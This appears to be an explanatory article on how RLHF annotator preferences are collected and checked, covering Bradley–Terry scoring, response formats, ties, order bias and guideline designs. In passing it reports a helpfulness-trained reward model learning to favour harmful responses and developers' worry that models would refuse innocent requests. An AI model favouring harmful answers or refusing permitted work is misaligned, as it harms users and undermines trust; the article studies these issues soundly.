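# How annotators' self-reported preferences are elicited and validated in preference-based model training

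## What an annotator's preference report is and how training uses it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including a rude or dangerous one. In a later stage called post-training, developers train it to answer requests usefully and avoid doing harm, partly with guidance from people. A company shows a person, called an annotator, two or more responses to the same request and asks which is better according to a criterion such as helpfulness, harmlessness, safety or fairness. The annotator's recorded answer is a preference report, whether or not it matches what the annotator thinks. Developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn these reports into changes in the model.

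Developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference data as a proxy for goals that developers cannot express as a function to optimise.

### One comparison, from the prompt to the trained model

Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book. In February 2025, two chatbots received the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in cheerful rhymed couplets and the other opens in a bowl of curved glass and mentions the fish's "three seconds of memory, they say", but neither is the right answer.

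When an annotator chooses which of two responses is more helpful, the simplest dataset format stores the choice as one entry containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The entry doesn't record how carefully the annotator read or how close the decision was.

Developers collect many such entries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. To save time, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this part of the data had far more comparisons than its roughly 33,000 prompts.

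The comparisons then train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the rhymed poem scores 3 and the other scores 1, the gap is 2 and the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. The reward model therefore predicts that annotators will choose the rhymed poem about 88% of the time. A gap of zero gives an even split, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Scores of 103 and 101 would also give 88%, because the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores.

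Training compares these predictions with what annotators chose. For each pair, the penalty (the loss) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the annotator reports preferring the rhymed poem and 2.13 if the annotator reports preferring the other. The correction to the scores is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the outcome the annotator did not choose, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. The surprising report therefore produces a correction about seven times as large as the report that confirms the prediction, whether the annotator noticed something important or clicked the wrong button.

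In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this step without human judgements, so the reward model had to extrapolate from the earlier reports. Because a language model can drift towards text that scores well but reads badly, the team also subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The method worked well enough for others to adopt it. Annotators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Direct preference optimization, a popular later variant, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons, so it depends on the same kind of reports.

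### Where human reports remain in use in 2026

Training now also uses two alternatives to human annotators. In AI feedback, a language model makes the comparison instead. The best-known version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which the judging model applies principles that people wrote. Verifiable rewards use no preferences. Instead, a program checks the answer, for instance by running the code that a model wrote. This works only for answers that can be checked. For everything else, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference comparisons and rubrics (written lists of requirements that a grader marks one by one) as the two dominant forms of supervision.

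*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that human feedback is still central to post-training, although companies now add synthetic data generated from written specifications of how a model should behave. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality, since a biased AI judge would distort the training target. Outsiders cannot easily determine exactly how much of the feedback is human. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it.

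Cost is the main argument for AI feedback. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put one human comparison at about $1.30 and one AI-made comparison at one to two cents, then trained three small open models on equal budgets of each. At every budget up to $1,000, AI-made data matched or beat every human dataset. Results from AI-made data stopped improving after a few hundred dollars, while results from human data on helpfulness kept improving and, at $13,000, overtook the best AI-made result for two of the three models. Human data on summarisation never caught up. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers, which might favour AI-made training data, though on 100 comparisons it agreed with two of the researchers roughly as often as they agreed with each other. Human reports therefore look like poor value for a small team, but a laboratory that can afford tens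 of thousands of them has a better case for using them, at least for helpfulness.

### What the pipeline takes for granted

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind RLHF: that the annotator has a preference between the responses, that the annotation task captures it, and that combining different annotators' answers recovers the true signal. In their view, how well these assumptions hold depends on the judgement being made. All three are probably close enough to true when one response is plainly better. They are less likely to hold for contested or unfamiliar judgements, such as whether an answer about politics is neutral, and such judgements are common when the criterion is harmlessness or fairness.

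A reward model that combines annotators' answers into one score per response cannot distinguish a weak consensus from a firm division. Suppose 60% of reports favour the rhymed poem. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that into a score gap of about 0.4. The gap is the same whether every annotator would pick rhyme six times in ten, or 60% of annotators would always pick it and the other 40% never would.

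The assumptions that an annotator has a preference and that the report captures it concern measurement, for which other fields have a better vocabulary. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They argue that annotation is measurement in the social scientist's sense. A team defines a concept, builds an instrument (here the question, instructions and interface), applies it to particular items, and then examines the results for reliability and validity. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how far it captures what it is meant to capture.

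A preference report can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the developers use "helpful" to mean that the user can act on the answer, but an annotator takes it to mean "informative", a confusion that Ghafouri and colleagues use as an example. The annotator sees ten pairs, each with a long encyclopaedic answer and a short list of steps, and picks the long answer every time. A month later, the annotator makes the same choices on the same pairs, so reliability is perfect. If the short list was the more usable answer in seven of the ten pairs, the annotator was right three times out of ten, and choosing at random would probably have done better. Agreement between annotators would also look excellent if a colleague read "helpful" the same way, because the two would agree on all ten pairs.

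Reliability still matters because it limits validity. If the criterion has one correct answer and an annotator reverses a choice when shown the same item again, one of the two choices was wrong.

In practice, researchers rely heavily on agreement between annotators. Most of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed calculated it and tried to get it high, partly because reviewers expect it, even though several said that high agreement need not mean correct answers. Researchers very rarely retest the same annotator. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found such tests in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics. RLHF papers often don't report even agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers that found no agreement statistics in most methodology sections.

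### Four ways a report can fail

The report in favour of the rhymed poem could be bad for several reasons. The annotator may have carelessly clicked on the left-hand response without reading either. Or they may have read both and had no settled view, but had to answer anyway. (Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude, and a preference that someone forms while answering a constructed preference.) The annotator may also have taken "helpful" to mean easy to read aloud to a child, when the developers cared about originality. Finally, the annotator may have misreported on purpose. For example, they may have judged the other poem more helpful but voted against it because they want chatbots to stop repeating myths about animals.

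All four cases produce the same dataset entry, but they do different damage to the fitted scores. Suppose the true score gap is 2 and a fifth of annotators answer by tossing a coin. The rhymed poem's share of the reports falls from 88% to about 80%, and the fitted gap shrinks to about 1.4. The better poem still scores higher, and collecting more reports makes the estimate of that smaller gap more precise. If instead more than half of the annotators share a misreading that favours the other poem just as strongly, the order of the two scores flips, and more reports from the same people only make the wrong order more certain. Deliberate misreporting can also flip the order if enough annotators favour the same wrong poem.

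The remedies also differ, and Harvey and colleagues built their classification around this point. Errors occur when the annotator did not follow the instructions, ambiguity when the instructions do not settle the answer, and impossibility when the item lacks the necessary information. Subjectivity covers answers that depend on the annotator's values or beliefs. Identity covers cases where the wrong kind of annotator did the work, as when someone passes a question about human preferences to a chatbot. Retraining or removing annotators can fix errors, but ambiguous instructions need rewriting. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to a fault in the task. Neither their classification nor that of Ghafouri and colleagues has a separate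 category for people who misreport to steer the model.

### What annotators are there to do

Calling a report a misreading assumes some account of what the annotator should have reported, and developers seldom give one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such accounts. The poem's line about the goldfish's three-second memory shows how far apart they are. Goldfish remember for much longer, so the line repeats a false belief, and the accounts differ on whether that makes the poem untruthful.

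On the extension account, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, so they should work out what the designers would say. If company guidelines allow folklore in verse, a poem that repeats folklore is truthful enough, even if the annotator disagrees. The designers can overrule any annotator's answer they dislike.

On the evidence account, annotators may know something that the designers do not. "Truthful" then means true, so an annotator who knows about fish should mark the poem down. Designers who ignore that judgement discard information. Coyne also allows for evidence about what a community thinks. The question is then whether most readers would find the line misleading.

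On the authority account, annotators have some right to decide. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree. On this account, the word "truthful" raises a policy question, such as how strict a chatbot should be about facts when it writes a poem. Coyne thinks a lone annotator lacks this authority, which requires a random or representative group and probably the developer's consent to be bound by the group's decisions.

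Each account calls for different questions, different people and different checks. The wordings below adapt Coyne's examples to truthfulness.

| Account | A fitting question | Whom to recruit | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this response meet the company's standard of truthfulness? | People who judge as the designers would | Comparison with the designers' answers; agreement between annotators |
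| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this response true? | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between annotators |
| Evidence about community views | Would most people find this response truthful? | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Neither of these: disagreement may be the finding |
| Authority | Should the system be able to give this response? | A random, representative sample | Neither of these: the group sets the standard |

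Some combinations are inconsistent. For example, a company cannot claim that its annotators speak for the public while removing those who disagree with its staff. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne compares this combination to a jury, whose verdict people accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how the members were chosen.

Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft threshold for hiring annotators. Anthropic's RLHF work of the same year is closer to a case of evidence, because it mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Neither project kept to one approach throughout. The InstructGPT team also asked applicants how well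 they could recognise speech that would be sensitive for different groups, which concerns what applicants knew independently of the researchers.

The choice of account also changes what counts as an error. An annotator who ignores company guidelines and reports a personal conviction has made an error under the extension account but is doing the job under the authority account.

Coyne advises running separate pipelines for separate qualities rather than looking for one account that fits them all. Designers can decide a chatbot's tone, but judging a medication dose requires evidence, and judging offensiveness requires evidence about community standards. Whether to take a stand on a political controversy is a matter for authority. Separate pipelines would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict, though that decision is already implicit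 in a single combined score.

The argument is conceptual and has little empirical support. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne suggests that an instruction like this leaves people unsure whether to apply company policy, their own judgement or community standards, which may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. This is plausible, but Coyne did not test it and leaves the effect of instructions on how annotators approach their task as a question for future research.

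## How the wording and format of the question shape the answer

An annotator who understands the criterion can still report only what the form allows. If the form has just two buttons, one for each of two poems about a goldfish, the annotator cannot record that the poems are about equal, that one is far better, or that both are bad. Developers choose among several response formats, and the choice affects both what annotators report and what a reward model can learn from their answers.

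| Format | What it records | What it loses | Usual training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which response is better | How much better; ties; doubt | One chosen and one rejected response |
| Choice with strength | Which is better, and roughly by how much | Whether either response is any good | A pair with a weight or a target gap |
| Ranking of several responses | The order of all of them | The size of the gaps | Every pair in the ranking |
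| Separate ratings | How good each response is on a fixed scale | Differences smaller than one step | The number, or a pair made by comparing two numbers |
| Tie, "unsure" or skip option | That the annotator did not choose | Often the reason | Usually none, because developers discard the item |

### Choices, rankings and ratings

Forced choice is the simplest format to train on. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset built for Nvidia, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) barred ties so that annotators would commit to a choice and look harder for small differences. If an annotator picks at random between two equally good responses, though, the pick enters the dataset as an ordinary preference. With many annotators per pair, the random picks would roughly cancel and the gap between the two fitted scores would stay near zero. But Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*,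 note that developers conventionally collect one judgement per pair, so training pushes the scores apart in whichever direction that annotator happened to pick.

Annotators can also report how strong a preference is. The Nvidia team offered "slightly better", "better" and "much better" for each response, which gives a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. The team then compared three losses, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model:

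$$L_{\text{plain}} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

If the reward model already scores the rhymed poem 2 points higher and an annotator reports that it is much better, the three losses give different corrections. The plain loss ignores the strength of the preference, so the correction is proportional to 0.12. The margin loss first subtracts 3 from the gap, as if the rhymed poem were a point behind, which raises the correction to 0.73. The scaled loss counts the report three times, which gives 0.36. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the plain and margin versions both scored 91.5 and the scaled version scored 92.7. The gain is modest and comes from one fairly small dataset, but recording preference strength required only two extra buttons on each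 side.

Strength labels work only if annotators mean the same thing by them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger dataset with the same six strengths, used annotators from two vendors. Judgements from the first vendor clustered around "better" in both directions, while those from the second clustered near the middle of the scale. The team suspected that the first vendor had trained its annotators to commit to a preference, though the second vendor's prompts may also have been easier. If the two groups merely use the words differently, a loss scaled by preference strength gives the first vendor's judgements about twice the weight of the second's. Some researchers drop the weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) kept only the "much better" judgements for its models, 291 out of 821, because annotators repeated their slight preferences less reliably.

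Ranking several responses at once, as in InstructGPT, produces many pairs, but the pairs are not independent. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so misreading one response can spoil eight labels. Best–worst scaling takes less work than full ranking because annotators pick only the best and worst items from a set. With four items, this settles every pair except the middle two, or five of the six possible pairs, as *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) explains.

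Separate ratings are the only format in the table that places a response on an absolute scale. A developer can use them to discard every response rated below 3 out of 5. Comparisons don't allow this, because the winner of a pair may still be poor. The reward model learns to predict the rating, and training penalises the squared error. On RewardBench, the Nvidia team's best rating-based model scored 93.0, almost the same as the best comparison-based one. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7, so the two kinds of report probably contain somewhat different information.

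One weakness of ratings is that the annotator has to remember what a score of 4 looks like. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after scoring several highly subjective texts, they tended to score the next ones lower than they otherwise would have. Labelling the options with words instead of numbers seems to help. In an experiment on an online labour market, *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) found that descriptive answer options were substantially more informative than numbers.

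### Ties, "unsure" and skipping

Combining annotators' ratings can still produce ties even when no annotator is allowed to report one. In the 2024 Nvidia dataset, most pairs had at least three annotators, and the team averaged the three most similar ratings and rounded to a whole number. If two annotators found one response slightly better and a third slightly preferred the other, the average rounded to zero. The team left out of training the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero.

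Annotators often declare a tie when they are allowed to. Ties made up 18% of the judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and between 30% and 40% of votes in three public datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. Developers usually discard ties because the basic Bradley–Terry model allows only two outcomes.

Statisticians solved that problem long ago. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model from 1967 and 1970 to language models. The older one, by Rao and Kupper, adds a parameter $\nu$ of at least 1 that sets how readily people declare ties:

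$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \nu e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chance of preferring B has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\nu = 2$, two equally scored poems tie a third of the time. When the scores differ by 2, annotators choose the better poem 79% of the time, choose the worse one 6% of the time and declare a tie 15% of the time. A tie is therefore evidence that the scores are close, and training on it moves them closer together.

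Early tests of modeling ties for language models had little data to use, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the absence of human preference data with ties as a limitation. More recently, *Reward Lightning* (2026) used tie labels to train a reward model for generated video, arguing that plain Bradley–Terry training often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, whereas the version with ties keeps those gaps near zero.

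It is less clear what annotators mean by a tie. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied ties in Chatbot Arena votes, which rating systems normally treat as evidence that two chatbots are equally good. Ties were about 37% more likely than usual on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but they were almost unrelated to how close the chatbots' ratings were. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including ties, by roughly 1% to 3% in relative terms. This is a good reason not to treat a tie as a sign of equally good chatbots, but a weaker reason not to use ties in a reward model, which scores individual responses. Two chatbots of very different ability can both correctly name the capital of France, and those two answers deserve the same score.

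A tie can also mean that both responses are bad or that the annotator can't tell, and separate buttons help distinguish these cases. Both Nvidia datasets had a "neither response is valid" option, and the 2025 team removed any sample where at least one annotator had used it. In a study of preferences about self-driving cars, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) required participants to report their confidence with each choice, which keeps hesitant answers in the data and marks them as hesitant. Skipping a pair loses the most information because the annotator leaves no report. People skip the pairs they find hard, so the remaining data make the task look easier than it was.

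AI annotators treat ties differently from people. *PARIKSHA* (2024) compared human and AI judgements in several languages. When human annotators found fabricated content in both responses, the AI judge picked a winner in 87% of cases, against 53% for humans. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared ties on only 4.25% of single-turn requests. A tie button may therefore not work the same way when a developer replaces people with a model.

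### When ratings and choices contradict each other

Suppose an annotator rates the two goldfish poems separately for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 7, judging each against their own idea of a good poem. The rhymed poem gets 6 because it is short and cheerful, and the other gets 5 because it starts slowly. A week later the same annotator sees the poems side by side and picks the slow one, because the rhymes now seem stale next to it. If the developers turn the ratings into a pair, the rhymed poem is the chosen response, but if they use the direct choice, it is the rejected one. The reward model would learn opposite preferences from the same annotator, even though the annotator was paying attention both times.

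Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured how often such conflicts occur. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Annotators could answer "equal" in the comparisons. People judged 500 pairs and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons and checked whether they matched the direct ones.

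| Ratings against direct comparison | Human annotators | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Equal ratings, but one response preferred | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Different ratings, but "equal" when compared | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The formats disagreed about 59% of the time for people and 58% for the AI. Most of those disagreements involve a tie in one format and a preference in the other, partly because of rounding. Someone who thinks one poem deserves 5.6 and the other 6.4 must give both a 6, but can still choose between them. Outright reversals are rarer, but when people expressed a preference in both formats, the two preferences were opposite about a third of the time.

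Two features of the design inflate these figures. First, thirteen people gave the ratings and a different thirteen made the comparisons, so some of the human contradictions are ordinary disagreements between people. Second, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both ratings and comparisons, but it had no "equal" option in the comparisons. The researchers asked it about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its answer changed. The model chose a winner each time, so the resulting ties (47%) show that its choice depended on the order, although the researchers describe them as hedging.

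The contradiction carried over to the trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on the AI's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. Human judges compared the selected responses with those of a stronger OpenAI model. Responses picked at random won 33.9% of these comparisons, compared with 39.2% for those selected by the rating-trained model and 45.1% for those selected by the comparison-trained model. When people rated the responses separately instead, the two models did about equally well, with the rating-trained model improving the win rate by 5 points and the comparison-trained model by 4.3. A team that trains and tests with comparisons could therefore overestimate its progress, since part of the gain depends on using the same format for both.

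Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people use both formats, which removed the main weakness of the human comparison. They took 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, each scored single responses from 1 to 5. At a different time and in a different order, they also chose between the paired responses or reported no preference. Two people judged every item. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

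Annotators gave the same verdict in both formats 60% of the time, about as often as two different annotators agreed when using the same format (54% with scores, 59% with choices). If a tie counts as compatible with any verdict, agreement across formats rises to 88%. The remaining 12% were outright reversals, close to the rate for people in the 2023 study.

Only about a quarter of the items that divided annotators in one format also divided them in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for the common claim that choices are more reliable than scores, and they suggest that the two formats may measure different things. But no annotator in the study repeated the same format, so some of the 40% mismatch may come from people changing their minds between sessions.

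The 2024 Nvidia data look much more consistent. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. Annotators saw both responses at once, rated them and then immediately chose, so they could make their answers match, and the team averaged the most similar reports. Even so, when two responses had equal ratings, annotators showed a consistent preference for one 45.5% of the time, so a five-point scale is, at the least, too coarse to replace a comparison.

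Task design also affects the labels AI annotators give. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) tested seven models and found that the size and direction of these effects varied by model, and that known effects in humans did not predict those in models. A model that gives the same label every time under one design may give a different label under another.

### Presentation order

Some annotators will favour a response because it appears first, on the left or at the top, while others will favour the one they read last. In the 2024 Nvidia data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The team couldn't say whether this was a recency effect or whether stronger models had happened to write more of the second responses.

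Scores collected one response at a time can help separate these explanations. Dsouza and Kovatchev found a similar lean, with annotators choosing the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. But the first responses had also scored higher when annotators saw them alone, so they were probably just better.

A more direct test for position bias is to show some pairs again with the positions swapped. *PARIKSHA* did this with a random 10% of comparisons and found that human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time. The AI judge was equally consistent, but consistency varies widely between models and tasks. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared summaries under forced choice, and swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts.

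The standard remedy is to randomise the order for each annotator. Suppose people pick the left-hand poem regardless of its content 10% of the time, and otherwise prefer the rhymed poem 88% of the time. The rhymed poem wins 89% of comparisons if it is always on the left, 79% if it is always on the right, and 84% if its position is random. Randomisation turns the bias into noise, which only more attentive annotators would remove. The noise shrinks the fitted score gap from the true 2 to about 1.7. With an AI judge, developers can run every pair in both orders, as Bansal and colleagues did, but a person would probably recognise the repeated pair.

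Order matters in other parts of the form too. In the labour market experiment from 2018, one group of raters saw six answer options in random order. They picked the first option 25% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from an even split. Some may not have read the options, and others may have stopped at the first one that roughly fitted. The order of the items also matters, as the Estonian annotator noticed. Shuffling items separately for each annotator prevents one unlucky sequence from affecting everybody, but it also means that no two people judge an item in the same context. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) recommends building several versions of the task and spreading the annotation across them, so that the quirks of one layout don't affect the whole dataset.

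### Changing the question to suit the algorithm

A small change of wording can change whose preference an annotator reports. Padmakumar and colleagues asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer answer A and how many answer B. An annotator who prefers a rhymed poem can still predict that only three people in ten would choose it. The label is then a predicted share of the public, which is useful to a developer who wants evidence about community views but not to one who wants the annotator's own judgement.

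In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the formula that the training algorithm assumes. Their tasks involved sequences of decisions, not chatbot answers. Participants watched a vehicle take two short paths on a grid, where each move loses a point, a coin earns one and reaching the destination earns 50.

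Two natural ways to compare such paths are partial return, which adds up the points earned along the path, and regret, which measures how far the path falls short of the best possible decisions. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the destination. One path spends three moves driving away from it and collects two coins, for a total of −1. The other spends three moves driving straight towards it, for a total of −3. The coin path's partial return is 2 points higher, but it leaves the vehicle nine moves from the destination, so the driver can finish with at most 40 points, compared with 44 on the direct route. The coin path therefore has a regret of 4 and the direct path a regret of 0. The logistic formula predicts that 88% of people will prefer the coin path if they judge by partial return, and that 98% will prefer the direct path if they judge by regret, so an algorithm that assumes the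 wrong rule will badly misinterpret their answers.

The researchers tried three ways to get people to choose according to a particular rule. The strongest was to show them each path's partial return or regret. Participants were free to ignore the numbers, but their choices moved significantly towards whichever quantity they saw. This shows that influence is possible, but it isn't a practical method, because a developer who could calculate the numbers would already know the reward function and wouldn't need the annotators.

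Training annotators is more practical. Two groups of ten each learned to calculate one of the quantities, regret or partial return, and practised choosing by it. Both then followed their rule significantly better than an untrained group did. The reward function learned from the regret group's choices improved, but the one learned from the partial-return group's choices did comparatively poorly, even though that group also followed its rule more closely.

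Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new groups on the delivery task and tested them on an unfamiliar one with a spaceship. The partial-return training carried over, but the regret training had no measurable effect on how well choices matched the rule. They suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and participants had to learn a second set of rules straight afterwards. The regret-trained participants reported more difficulty staying focused. Untrained people's choices were also fairly close to the regret rule, which left less room for improvement.

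The simplest intervention changed only the question. One group saw "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The paths stayed the same, whereas studies such as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reword the items being judged. With nine people per group, the wording about outcomes shifted answers slightly but significantly towards partial return, while the wording about decisions shifted them towards regret by too little to distinguish from chance. In a version of the task with random teleportation, a question designed to encourage a third rule significantly shifted answers towards regret instead. Wording evidently matters, but designers can't reliably predict its effect without testing it.

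One objection is that coaching annotators until their answers fit the algorithm may destroy the information the developers wanted, and that improving the algorithm seems more honest. The researchers reply that they leave the person's underlying reward function alone and change only how people turn it into a choice. Someone whose valuation of coins and arrivals hasn't changed can answer a question about outcomes or a question about decisions, and the algorithm has to interpret the answer according to which question it was. The researchers also point out that even a perfect description of how people choose might be too awkward to build an algorithm on.

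The reply is convincing for the grid, because the researchers taught everyone the point values beforehand. There was a known reward function to leave unchanged, and they could check the learned version against it. Chatbot annotators have no such point values for helpfulness. If annotators form their preferences while answering, a question about "better immediate outcomes" may help create the values it is meant to reveal, and there is no independent record to check. How much this matters depends on the annotators' role. Training them to apply the company's standard is harmless if they are extending the designers' judgement, but it defeats the purpose if they are supposed to have authority of their own.

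The conflict between partial return and regret also mostly disappears for single chatbot answers, where there is only one step to judge. It could reappear as developers train models on long conversations and tasks with many steps. For these cases, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets under different questions. An annotator can truthfully report both that winning a lottery is better than losing it and that buying the ticket was a bad decision, as long as the developers record which question each answer belongs to.

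## How annotators are told to judge helpfulness, harmlessness, safety and fairness

Annotation questions, whatever their format, usually contain a word such as "helpful" or "safe" that someone has to define. Developers can leave the definition to each annotator, write a manual, ask about each criterion separately, or break a criterion into rules and ask about each rule. Four projects from 2022 and 2023 each relied mainly on one of these approaches.

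### Four early designs

Anthropic gave its annotators the least guidance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), annotators chatted with a model and chose between two responses at every turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and chose the more harmful response, which the developers then treated as the worse one. The team mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant because it wanted to test a training method, not to define good behaviour. It also hoped that varied judgements would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

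OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, defines a helpful model as one that helps users solve their task, an honest model as one that doesn't fabricate or mislead, and a harmless model as one that causes no physical, psychological or social harm. The manual OpenAI gave annotators was more specific. Helpfulness included answering the question the user meant to ask, not rambling, and not assuming that "football" means the American game. Truthfulness included correcting a false premise in the user's question. Harmlessness included avoiding damage to property, bad real-world advice and biased language about a group. The manual also told annotators which criteria to prioritize when they conflicted and, in borderline cases, to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

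Annotators for Safe RLHF, a 2023 project from Peking University, judged separately which response in each pair was more helpful and which was safer. The developers trained one model on the helpfulness judgments and another on the safety judgments, then trained the chatbot to score well on the first while keeping the harm predicted by the second under a limit. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the university's public dataset also includes specific categories of harm, such as white-collar crime, and a single overall preference.

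For Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, DeepMind divided good behaviour into 23 rules. Annotators received one rule at a time, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then reported whether it had. DeepMind also collected their preferences between responses.

OpenAI changed the priorities it gave annotators partway through the InstructGPT project. While labelling the training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If the model lost a comparison in the final evaluation because it had helped with something dangerous, it may therefore have been doing what the training annotators had rewarded. The developers were open about the change. They were considering teaching the model to refuse some requests, but worried that it would start refusing innocent ones, and thought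 that different applications would need different limits. They also amended the manual whenever annotators found it confusing, so two entries in the same dataset may follow different definitions of "helpful".

### One borderline request under each design

Suppose a user asks, "How can I see where my partner's phone is?" The partner may have lost the phone, or the user may be stalking the partner. One response names a tracking app and explains how to install it and hide its icon. The other declines to help track people and suggests talking to the partner. The table shows what a conscientious annotator would probably report about each response.

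| Design | What the annotator reports | Response the developers treat as better |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness task | The tracking answer is more helpful | Tracking answer |
| Anthropic, red-teaming task | The tracking answer is more harmful | Refusal |
| InstructGPT, training data | The tracking answer ranks higher | Tracking answer |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | The refusal ranks higher | Refusal |
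| Safe RLHF | The tracking answer is more helpful; the refusal is safer | Refusal, if the tracking answer exceeds the harm limit |
| Sparrow | The tracking answer breaks a rule; the refusal doesn't | Refusal, if the list has a suitable rule |

The annotator's opinion of the two responses is the same in every row. Only the instructions differ.

In Anthropic's design, the label depends on whether the annotator was doing the helpfulness or the harmlessness task. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on data from one task did much worse on the other than the 50% expected by chance. A model trained mainly on helpfulness data had therefore learned to favour harmful responses, presumably because they give users what they asked for. Training on a mixture of both datasets largely solved the problem, especially for larger models.

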